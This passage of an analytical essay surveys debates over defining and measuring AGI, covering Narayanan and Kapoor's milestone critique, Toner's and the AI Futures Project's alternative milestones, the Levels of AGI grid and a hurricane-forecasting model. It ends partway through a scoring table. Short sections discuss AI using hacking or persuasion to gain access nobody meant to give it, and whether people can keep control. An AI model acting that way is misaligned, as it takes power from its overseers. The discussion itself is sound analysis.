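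To its credit, the consultancy Forrester published its criteria for AGI in August 2025, a year before Astra. But a system can reach its lowest stage, "competent AGI", while working only within a specific domain and under close supervision, and such a system is hard to call general.

### Abilities missing in spring 2026

Todd argued in the spring that AI was not yet AGI, listing things that almost all people did better than then-current systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Several of those comparisons look different by late 2026.

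He wrote that AI often failed at simple web navigation. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous model scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra is no longer a novice at using a computer, though it still fails more than a quarter of the tasks.

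Todd also ranked AI below human experts at original research. In September OpenAI put forward a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. By the company's account, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society rightly says that another model's discovery can't be credited to Astra. But the proof is still evidence that AI is narrowing the gap Todd described, at least in mathematics, and it may qualify for the superhuman tier that Chen and colleagues thought unnecessary to their case.

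AI has advanced unevenly at physical work. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports on a November benchmark in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. All nine models tested could steer the robot through a warehouse, the closest task in the benchmark to Todd's example of piloting a drone. None got a single piece of laundry into a washing machine, and they placed five dishes in total across 90 dishwasher trials. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a similar pattern in GPT-6 Astra, which could arrange number tiles to form the largest possible number but struggled with precise movements. AI probably still cannot make a sandwich, another of Todd's examples.

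AI still lacks lasting memory. Todd said that it couldn't learn from experience for longer than about a week. Forrester, otherwise generous to Astra, found that Astra's learning ended with the session and that it didn't adapt to a person's preferences over months. Notes help somewhat. The models in the humanoid benchmark had five practice runs at each task and could save instructions for later, which is a little like learning on the job.

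The evidence on long projects is weaker. Todd's example was organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and a benchmark of 40-minute tasks is a poor guide to a job that takes weeks. His Pokémon example requires an AI to learn an unfamiliar game and keep playing for days. Astra can largely do the first, since it needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels, but those games are short. None of these benchmarks tests whether an AI running a vending machine would fall for a scam, which is also on Todd's list.

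### What the dispute is about

Much of the disagreement would remain even if both sides agreed on all the facts. Both accept, for instance, that present systems forget. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares these systems to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and sees no reason to deny that such people are generally intelligent. He is right by the standard of Chen and colleagues, but the forgetting is a serious defect by Todd's, because no firm would replace its accountant with someone who forgot every client overnight.

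*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the commentary, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because their argument, even if it succeeds, shows only that AI deserves a description we already give to ordinary people. They explicitly exclude speed, efficiency and profitability from their definition, so their conclusion can't support the predictions about growth and jobs that usually accompany the term AGI.

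The remaining disagreement is over two factual questions, how far notes can replace memory and how long a system can work before it goes off course. One test would be to give an AI the bathroom job, with a late decorator, the wrong paint and a disputed invoice, and compare its results with those of ordinary people. Chen and colleagues could still hold their view if the AI failed, since they don't require AGI to have every ability. Todd would have to change his mind if AI did as well as skilled people at this and at most other work.

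## The case that AGI is not a milestone

Todd and Huang disagree about whether AGI has arrived, but both treat its arrival as important. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argued in May 2025, in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that it isn't. OpenAI had just released o3, a model that could search the web and use other tools while it reasoned, and some commentators were calling it AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't think this was crazy, but they argued that if a company announced AGI, businesses, governments and safety researchers would have no reason to do anything differently the next day.

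### The comparison with the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil that AGI would lack the two properties that made the atomic bomb a milestone, though people often think of AGI, like the bomb, as a goal that a team either reaches or doesn't. Nobody who saw the bomb explode could doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded. Its effects also came at once, because it helped to end the Second World War and then changed the relations between states.

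AGI would not have immediate effects because diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, takes time. After a better model appears, someone has to build products with it, workers have to learn to use them, firms have to reorganise and lawmakers may have to change the rules. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan gives the example of factories. Owners first put electric power where the steam engine had been, which didn't work well. The gains came when they moved power to wherever a task needed it and rebuilt the factory around the assembly line, which took about 40 years. Narayanan expects the "drop-in" AI worker to disappoint in the same way. Aschenbrenner could answer that an AI worker, unlike an electric motor, can work out where it fits, and the history of electricity can't show whether that is true.

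If AGI is like the atomic bomb, the country that builds it first gains a decisive advantage, and a "Manhattan Project for AGI" makes sense. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that hundreds of thousands of AI specialists work in private companies, so secrets leak and rivals catch up. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies' models were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, but that China was much further behind in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training. If adoption takes decades, they think those gaps matter more than a lead of a few months in models. But they say in a footnote that they haven't analysed military AI, which is a large omission when the comparison is with a weapon. An army might gain a lot from a lead of a few months without waiting for the rest of the economy to reorganise.

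### Three families of definition

AGI would also be hard to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor group its definitions by whether they are based on a system's impact on the world, its internal workings, or its behaviour in tests, and find a flaw in each group. They think the underlying problem is that people care about AGI because of its expected effects but have to define it by properties of the system, which are only weakly linked to those effects.

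AI Snake Oil gives OpenAI's charter as an example of defining AGI by its impact, because the charter refers to AI that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". It acknowledges the appeal of this definition, since such AI would obviously matter. But it argues that outperforming people at most work would be a fact about the world, not the system. Whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends on the products companies build around it, how employers reorganise and what the law allows. For instance, society won't let AI run large medical experiments on people, so no AI can do the whole job of a medical researcher, however capable it is. AI Snake Oil therefore calls it a "category error" to test a system alone in a laboratory to see whether it outperforms people at their jobs.

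The medical example confuses permission with ability. A surgeon who moves to a country that doesn't recognise her licence isn't allowed to operate there, but she still knows how. Someone could likewise define AGI as AI that would outperform people if we let it. Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument against that definition. They argue that nobody can simulate the messiness of real jobs well enough to show what a system could do in them, so we would have to put it to work to find out. A system's effects after release also depend on choices that people haven't made yet. For both reasons, they conclude that people can only recognise AGI in retrospect. In September 2025 they went further in the same newsletter, by then renamed AI as Normal Technology, and wrote that we might not know even afterwards, partly because the concept is so imprecise.

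"AGI is not a milestone" argues that we won't know whether AI can do most work until it has spread everywhere, which overstates how long we would have to wait. Doctors don't need to treat the whole population to learn that a drug works. If a few hundred firms gave an AI a wide range of jobs for a year, we would learn a lot about what it could do elsewhere. The trial would be slow and expensive, and it would miss the jobs that the law closes to AI, but it could still give an answer years before AI had transformed the economy.

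Some definitions of AGI depend on whether a system's internal workings let it understand cause and effect, plan and learn as people do. Researchers can't easily see this, so they use behaviour as a proxy, as in the Turing test, and sooner or later someone builds a system that passes without the humanlike abilities the test was meant to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that whether a system has these abilities matters little for their purposes. AI is superhuman at some things and worse than a toddler at others, so it will probably have large effects long before it resembles a person in every respect.

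The most common definitions of AGI are based on behaviour, which in practice means performance on benchmarks. For example, one question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines parity between human and machine intelligence by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Developers can build systems that do well on such tests without being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much more competent version of o3 that is superhuman at chess because it can download a chess program. They expect that it would still fail badly at many real tasks, even though it would plausibly meet some definitions of AGI.

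Narayanan and Kapoor do think some capability thresholds matter. In *AI as Normal Technology* they describe plans to turn their agent leaderboard into a system that warns when AI agents cross thresholds that are necessary, though not always sufficient, for transformative effects in particular fields. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no capability threshold has special significance, unless they mean that no single threshold matters for every field at once. Their explanation of the disagreement over o3 suggests that they do. They guess that people judged the model with different fields in mind, and that the distance between a general ability and a useful product varies enormously from field to field.

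### Capability and power

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI". In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor use his definition to separate capability from power, which they think people confuse when discussing AI risk. Amodei says that powerful AI could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult software from scratch. Narayanan and Kapoor call these capabilities because they concern the tasks a system can solve. Amodei also says that powerful AI could act on the internet, give directions to people, order materials and direct experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor call this power, meaning the ability to change the environment. An AI can order materials only if someone gives it an account and a budget.

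They conclude that AI development has no critical point after which people can't stay in control. However capable AI becomes, people can choose to keep it as a tool and not let it act without oversight. They expect business incentives to discourage careless deployment, as they think has happened with self-driving cars, and want regulation to strengthen those incentives where necessary.

The distinction is useful, since proving a theorem doesn't give anyone power, but their conclusion is less secure. The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that intelligence has always tended to bring power. The most powerful people may not be the cleverest, but they can hire clever people, and an AI could hire people and other AIs. Some capabilities also help a system gain access that nobody meant to give it. A system that excels at finding software flaws might break into an account,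 and a very persuasive one might convince someone to grant it access.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the objection about persuasion by predicting, in AI as Normal Technology, that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But this is a prediction about capability, and they had said that people could keep control regardless of capability. They also write that "we" can choose how much power to give AI, but thousands of companies and governments will choose separately. They acknowledge that someone can accept their economic argument without accepting their argument about safety.

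### From "normal technology" to the missing quadrant

The milestone essay applies ideas from *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay that Narayanan and Kapoor had published a month earlier with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the label doesn't mean that AI will have small effects. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. Their later guide to the longer essay, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, restates the thesis that a long causal chain connects a more capable model to its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They add that people shouldn't become more sympathetic to the thesis when a model disappoints, or more sceptical after a breakthrough. This is consistent, but it means that very little of what happens in a laboratory could show them to be wrong.

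Their view of automated AI research has changed more. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to AI that could improve itself, and they gave the subject little space because they believed the main obstacles to superintelligence lay outside the AI systems. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that the whole framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as self-improving AI. In the same talk, published in AI as Normal Technology, he distinguished self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence, and argued that none of them implies any of the others. He compared treating them as one thing to explorers using one name for all the islands of Hawaii, which works until their ship gets close.

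He agreed that AGI is already here in one sense. He thinks present models could transform the economy without further improvement once people overcome the barriers to using them, which may take a couple of decades. If he is right, AI has already passed the economically important threshold without an explosion.

In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation called STABL. They explained its worldview with a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people see the bottlenecks clearly but want to protect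 existing professions and rules from change. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the remaining quadrant, which takes both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to explain how their view differs from others. People who expect superintelligence to quickly cure nearly every disease overlook clinical trials, which take years. Their critics point this out and stop there. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change.

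They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they value institutions as a source of stability, but they now say that institutions need serious reform. They have also prioritised a subject they barely discussed in 2025, AI that automates AI research, and their first research question is how to measure progress towards it. They still doubt that it is near, partly because expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced in their first tests.

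### When AI runs the company

In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, interviewer Yascha Mounk objected that change on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal", even if it takes decades. oliviahelens accepts that institutions may adopt AI slowly, but says this describes the institutions and not the technology. A slow transformation can still be of a new kind, and earlier technologies helped people think, whereas AI can do some of the thinking itself.

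The word "normal" is hardest to defend for AI that runs companies. An AI that could make most of the decisions in a large firm would be close to AGI on almost any definition. Narayanan doesn't say such an AI is impossible. According to AI as Normal Technology, he told an audience that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people is "already dystopian", even if the AI does what its makers intended, because it would harm human dignity and democracy. He wants policy and politics to prevent it. So "normal" is partly a recommendation, as he and Kapoor acknowledge. As a description it fails here, because electricity could not run a company and governments never had to prevent it from doing so.

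This doesn't make AGI a milestone, though, because companies would hand over decisions one at a time and at different speeds. We could infer little about when they did so from the date some laboratory's model first became good enough to make those decisions.

### AI that speeds its own adoption

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the scenario AI 2027, in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation in a laboratory, with the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect progress to need constant feedback between research and real-world use. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, also disputes the claim that AI will spread slowly. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest adopters will set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals have been slow to adopt machine learning for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT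 for clinical decisions. They didn't need a hospital committee or a training course, because talking to a language model is a bit like consulting a colleague.

People take up AI quickly as a tool, but that doesn't show that work reorganises around it equally fast. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still sees the patient and takes responsibility for the result. The AI Futures Project suggests that superintelligence could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. That might help with approvals and paperwork, but not with delays that have other causes, such as when a drug's side effects take five years to appear.

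Narayanan and Kapoor can't treat the bottlenecks as fixed either. If simulations could replace part of a clinical trial, better AI would directly shorten one of the delays their argument relies on. The effect probably varies by industry.

The argument that AGI would be a milestone is much stronger inside the AI companies. They face little regulation, know how to use AI and don't need anyone's permission to use their newest models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though these systems can't yet design their own successors. In the normal-technology framework, the longest delays come from adoption and reorganisation, and both can be quick in this industry. The need for experiments and computing power still limits the pace, but these limits differ from the ones that slowed the electric factory.

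### Thresholds that nobody sees

A threshold can matter even if nobody notices when it is crossed. Once each infected person infects more than one other on average, an outbreak that would have died out begins to grow. Hospitals fill weeks later, and epidemiologists may only work out afterwards when the threshold was crossed.

AI research might have a threshold like this, at the point where an intelligence explosion can sustain itself. The AI Futures Project expects something similar, but says its model has no discontinuities, only a curve that gets very steep. It compares the curve to Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerous to ski. The comparison with the bomb doesn't refute this view, because the view doesn't depend on a visible or instant event. Narayanan and Kapoor largely concede this. In AI Snake Oil, they allowed that self-improvement might cause sudden changes and called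 for early warning of it. But they added that AGI and self-improvement might each arrive without the other, in which case AGI isn't the threshold to watch for.

Chess had a threshold closer to the one Todd describes, where AI stops needing people. According to oliviahelens, the former world champion Garry Kasparov argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone, but the human partner had stopped adding anything around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess unusual because speed matters so much in it, and they expect people with AI to stay ahead of AI alone in most work. oliviahelens replies that people weren't close to the limit in predicting protein shapes either, where speed wasn't the problem. Her examples show that a single field can have such a threshold, but not that many fields will cross it together, as they would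 have to for "AGI" to be the right name for it.

AGI would still give some institutions a reason to act. On Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and forecasts its adoption separately. According to one commenter, he thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI. If adoption took that long, AGI would have little immediate effect, but schools, pension funds and tax authorities would have several years' notice of a very large change. A good result from a year-long trial across a few hundred firms would be strong enough evidence for them to act on, but a company's announcement would not, since companies have their own reasons to make one.

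## The case for judging AI by specific capabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any single threshold matters for every field, though they want early warning of thresholds in particular fields. Toner reaches a similar view for a different reason. She thinks "AGI" was a useful term while AI was far from meeting any definition of it. In her view, it stopped being useful as early as November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was clearly general but worse than people at most things.

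Since then, serious people have announced AGI's arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others have put it a decade or more away. Toner worries that such people can talk to each other without noticing that they mean different things by the term. One may mean a chatbot with a search tool, and another an AI that could run civilisation without us. A forecast about jobs that makes sense for the chatbot would be absurd for the other system.

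### What to say instead

Toner finds that some people use "AGI" to predict that AI still has a long way to go. She suggests that they say so directly, or say "superintelligence", which she thinks is still distant enough for the word to work as "AGI" did twenty years ago. One of her readers disagrees, having already seen misleading definitions of superintelligence.

Others mean that life will change abruptly at some point, and Toner suggests four milestones for them. The first is fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. The second is AI as adaptable as humans, which could lead to lasting job losses. The third is self-sufficient AI, which could do without humanity because it would need nobody to supply its chips or electricity. The fourth is AI that is conscious or has moral status for some other reason, which should change how we treat it.

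Each of these calls for different evidence. An AI company could find out from its own work whether AI has automated its research. Self-sufficiency depends on mines, factories and power stations as much as on any model. Moral status is not a capability, so a system could pass every exam without settling the question. Adaptability is the least novel of the four, because it is close to Chollet's existing definition of general intelligence. Toner has in effect given one meaning of AGI its own name, which still helps because listeners then know which meaning the speaker intends.

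Todd has a longer list. He would watch for AI that automates coding, partly because selling it would pay for further research. He would also watch for AI that automates AI research, science in general, most remote work, and eventually most work of any kind. Finally, he would watch for AI that can make its own chips, solar panels and software, which is close to Toner's self-sufficient AI. Toner cares about such a system because it could do without people, while Todd cares because it could set off an "industrial explosion", in which production expands its own capacity.

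### Five milestones with exact tests

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has gone furthest in replacing the term "AGI". In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group says it has basically abandoned the term, except as a loose name for a bundle of milestones. It defines five milestones, each with a test that involves imagining the system in today's world.

| Milestone | What it means | The test |
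|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI replaces the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI | Without human coders, and with 5% of the company's computing power, the AI keeps the project moving as fast as human coders without AI would |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI makes all human AI researchers obsolete | With 1% of the computing power, the AI has the research taste of a staff who are all as good as the best researcher; it must also be an automated coder |
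| Superintelligent AI researcher | The AI's lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one | The same comparison, measured in standard deviations, with the same limits on computing power |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | AI at least matches the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once |
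| Artificial superintelligence | The AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | The same 95% of jobs, done at that higher level |

"Research taste" means skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The AI Futures Project separates it from coding because an AI that writes flawless code may still run the wrong experiments.

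To say what "twice the lead" means, the group converts ability into rarity. It imagines drawing endless researchers from the process that produced the real ones, as if from parallel Earths, and asks what fraction p of them the AI would beat. It then turns p into a number of standard deviations above the median, s, using the normal distribution. A superintelligent AI researcher has to satisfy

s(AI) − s(top) = 2 × (s(top) − s(median))

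The median researcher scores zero, so the AI must score three times as high as the top researcher. If the top researcher is one in a thousand, s(top) is about 3.1 and the AI needs about 9.3. Roughly one in 10^20 human researchers would be that good, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived. The definition is exact, but nobody could observe whether a system had reached 9.3 or only 8.

The tests for the automated coder and the top-expert-dominating AI are much closer to something people could try. For example, a company could test for an automated coder by taking its human coders off a project for a month. Even the "95% of remote jobs" test is specific enough for people to argue about clearly, unlike "most economically valuable work."

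### Transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, instead classified AI by its effect. He was helping the grant-maker Open Philanthropy choose which problems to fund, so he asked what the most significant developments in history were and whether AI could match them. He called AI "transformative" if it brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

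Karnofsky knew that this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed version with three ways for AI to qualify. AI might be able to do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that later gets most of the credit for such a transition. It might be able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or over half of the world's wages, in 2016, for about what it costs to employ people. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive the transition itself.

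An AI that excels in a few fields and performs poorly elsewhere could count as transformative, and Karnofsky wanted the term to include such systems. Todd likes the term for the same reason, but points out that it doesn't indicate which systems would be transformative. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone similarly found it far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

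The term "transformative AI" is also hard to apply in advance. On two of Karnofsky's routes, whether AI was transformative depends on what caused a historical transition, which people can judge only once the transition is well under way. Only the route through jobs and wages describes something people could test beforehand, and it resembles OpenAI's definition of AGI. The term was good for deciding in 2016 whether the subject deserved money, but it is much less useful for deciding what to test next month.

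### Is generality the wrong aim?

Toner and Todd want better names for what AI may become. Other researchers object to generality itself as a goal.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that even humans are not general. They say evolution made us good at what our survival required, such as walking and recognising objects, and we mistake those skills for generality because we can't see our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, who is bad at chess compared with a program that isn't hard to write. Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that the brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these. That is true, but it is mainly an objection to the word "general". Comparing AI with people requires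 knowing what people can do, but it doesn't require people to be able to do everything.

Goldfeder and colleagues begin their case for specialisation with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. They argue that, with limited computing power, a system that concentrates on one task will outperform one that divides its resources among many. They would therefore not use the same AI to fold proteins and laundry. The theorem only weakly supports their argument, because it covers all possible problems, including vast numbers with no pattern to learn. The problems people care about often share structure, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help.

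Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills, but it still requires at least as much breadth as any definition of AGI, since it covers every task humans can do and adds others. They also leave it to others to decide which of those extra tasks are useful.

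Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper at the ICML machine learning conference. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, including a false impression that researchers agree on their goals. The trap most relevant to measurement is "generality debt". Programmers speak of technical debt when they take a shortcut that somebody will have to fix later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think researchers do something similar when they call a system general and put off deciding what it is for. They list eight things that researchers have meant by generality, from the variety of tasks a system can do to whether it copes with data it never saw in training. A developer who hasn't chosen among these meanings can't say what would count as the system failing.

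They want researchers to set highly specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more disciplines and communities help choose them. They can't rule out that someone will find a better definition of AGI, but they doubt it would help much, because AGI appeals as a single vision for the whole field and the word now carries so much hype. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is harder to define than AGI, though they would say we already know how to check whether a given tool meets the needs of the patients or students who use it.

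Both papers are mostly about what researchers should try to build, but a poorly chosen goal can still be a useful measure. Engineers, for example, paint flood levels on bridges without wanting the river to reach them.

### A model that forecasts hurricanes

Google DeepMind's hurricane model shows how much a specific measure can reveal. The model, described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, Nature, August 2026), takes the recent state of the global atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and feeds that prediction back in until the forecast reaches 15 days. It repeats this at least 50 times with random variations, which gives forecasters a range of possible storms.

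Alet and colleagues tested the AI model on storms from 2023 and 2024, each year using a version trained only on data from earlier years. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were wrong by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading global physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The European system was that accurate only up to about 3.75 days ahead, so the AI model gives forecasters roughly 30 more hours at the same accuracy. The AI model also predicted wind strength better than a high-resolution American model built specially for hurricanes. The researchers estimate that the improvements in position and wind strength are each worth about ten years of progress at the previous rate.

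Google DeepMind's hurricane model has performed well in real use. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by September it had predicted storms' paths that year more accurately than even the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. In October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

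Specific measures also show where the model is weak. When Alet and colleagues added it to the Hurricane Center's usual average of several models, errors in position fell by 28% on average but errors in wind strength fell by only 6%, so the physics-based models still contribute a good deal. Sudden strengthening remains difficult to predict. Of all the cases that the model predicted or that actually happened, it got about half right at best, though earlier models got less than 30%. Forecasters told KJZZ that they don't know why its forecasts are right or wrong.

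This forecasting model would score close to zero on the ten-domain test of Hendrycks and colleagues because it can't read a sentence. Anyone who followed only AGI scores would miss a decade's progress in forecasting hurricanes. Forecast error in kilometres measures capability, but impact depends on what people do with the extra day of warning. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) credits the model with helping the Hurricane Center warn Jamaica before Hurricane Melissa in 2025. Whether such warnings save lives depends on officials ordering evacuations and people leaving.

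The model is also a less clear example of specialisation than it seems. Ferran Alet, who leads the work, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that Google has no hurricane-specific model, only its everyday weather model pushed to its limits. Training on ordinary weather together with records of nearly 5,000 storms improved forecasts of both. A global model thus beat the hurricane specialist at the specialist's own task. Goldfeder and colleagues can rightly say that weather is still one domain, but the advice to specialise is then incomplete unless it specifies how broad the domain should be.

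### Vague edges and missing entries

Named capabilities can be vague too. The AI Futures Project's forecast for the automated coder relies on the evaluation group METR's measure of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take people. One of the forecasters wonders whether the milestone needs AI that succeeds 80% of the time at tasks lasting a month or 100 years, a 1,200-fold difference. The milestone has also changed. The AI Futures Project's earlier version, the "superhuman coder", had to match a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each. The automated coder only has to replace the company's actual coders.

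This vagueness is less of a problem than the vagueness of AGI. People who disagree about whether AI has automated coding at a particular company could settle much of the argument by testing whether the company can do without its coders. People who disagree about whether AI has reached AGI may first have to agree on what the term requires, such as whether an AI must be able to do physical work like plumbing.

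A precisely defined milestone doesn't guarantee predictable effects, either. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the outcomes after AI takes over AI research range from superintelligence within months to rapid progress that stalls until more computing power arrives. A precise definition helps people recognize the milestone, but they still need separate evidence about what happens next.

Lists also leave things out. Neither Toner's four milestones nor Todd's six capabilities include breaking into computer systems or persuading people to act against their interests, though either could help an AI gain power that nobody meant to give it. Toner and Todd weren't trying to be exhaustive, but a government that used either list as its warning system would miss these abilities. Waiting for AGI wouldn't solve the problem, because AI's abilities don't arrive together. An AI that could do nearly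 everything people do would have the missing abilities too, but a system could become dangerously good at hacking years earlier. It would be better to keep testing for abilities that aren't on the list, and to expect the list to change.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a different reply in June 2026, arguing that a destination can be real even if it looks vague from nearby. A driver heading for London can't say which house marks the edge of the city, but she still gets there. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AGI means nothing, but Toner's claim is narrower. She expects people to look back and see that AGI was always a fuzzy cloud, and London is fuzzy in the same way. A vague destination is useful for setting a direction from far away, but someone who is already close and has a particular need, such as finding a hospital, needs a more specific one.

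The evidence so far favours Toner. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in Noema in October 2023 that AGI was already here, and three years later the leading systems still lack the lasting memory that Hendrycks and colleagues require. Irving's reply would be stronger if AI met all the main definitions within a couple of years of each other. A single name would then do little harm, and historians would probably use it.

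## Scoring AI against the range of human abilities

Toner and Todd would replace "AGI" with narrower milestones. Other researchers keep the term and try to make it measurable by listing human abilities and checking which ones an AI system can match. To score a system this way, they have to choose the tests, the people to compare it with, and a way to combine good and bad results, and each choice can change the score a lot.

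### A grid of depth and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on two scales. Performance has six levels and measures how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks at which the system reaches that standard, and is classed only as narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
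|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Does not apply | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants | None |
| 3: Expert | At or above the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None |
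| 4: Exceptional | At or above the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question. Morris and colleagues would compare an AI's English essays with those of adults who are literate and fluent in English, so "Competent" is a higher bar than matching the typical person.

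Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 as level 1, "Emerging AGI". The chatbots could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but were still at the Emerging level for most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. The paper therefore lists them twice, as Competent narrow AI for a few tasks and as Emerging AGI overall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) misreports this as "Competent" narrow AI and no level of AGI. The latest revision of the paper by Morris and colleagues, from September 2025, renames level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but keeps the 2023 ratings and doesn't rate newer systems.

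Morris and colleagues deliberately offer no benchmark, so nobody can settle where a new system belongs on the grid. They think it is easier to show that a system falls short of a level than that it has reached one, since a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. To show that a system has reached a level, testers would need a broad set of tasks that they keep adding to. The grid requires a given standard on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%. An AI that matches the median skilled adult on 60 tasks out of 100 is a Competent AGI if "most" means a majority, but falls well short if it means something like 90%.

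Another weakness is that a system can become much more general without moving on the grid. A chatbot that learned a hundred new tasks at the Emerging level would stay in the same cell. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 to treating generality as a yes-or-no property and proposed five levels instead, based on how broad a range of tasks an agent has mastered.

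### Ten abilities from intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues base their choice of tasks on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many different tests and studying which scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever lies behind this pattern general intelligence, or *g*. The theory places broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, below *g*, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which name goes with which face, below the broad ones.

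Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten groups of abilities from this theory and made each worth 10 points. They scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27 and GPT-5 (2025) at 57.

| Ability group | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
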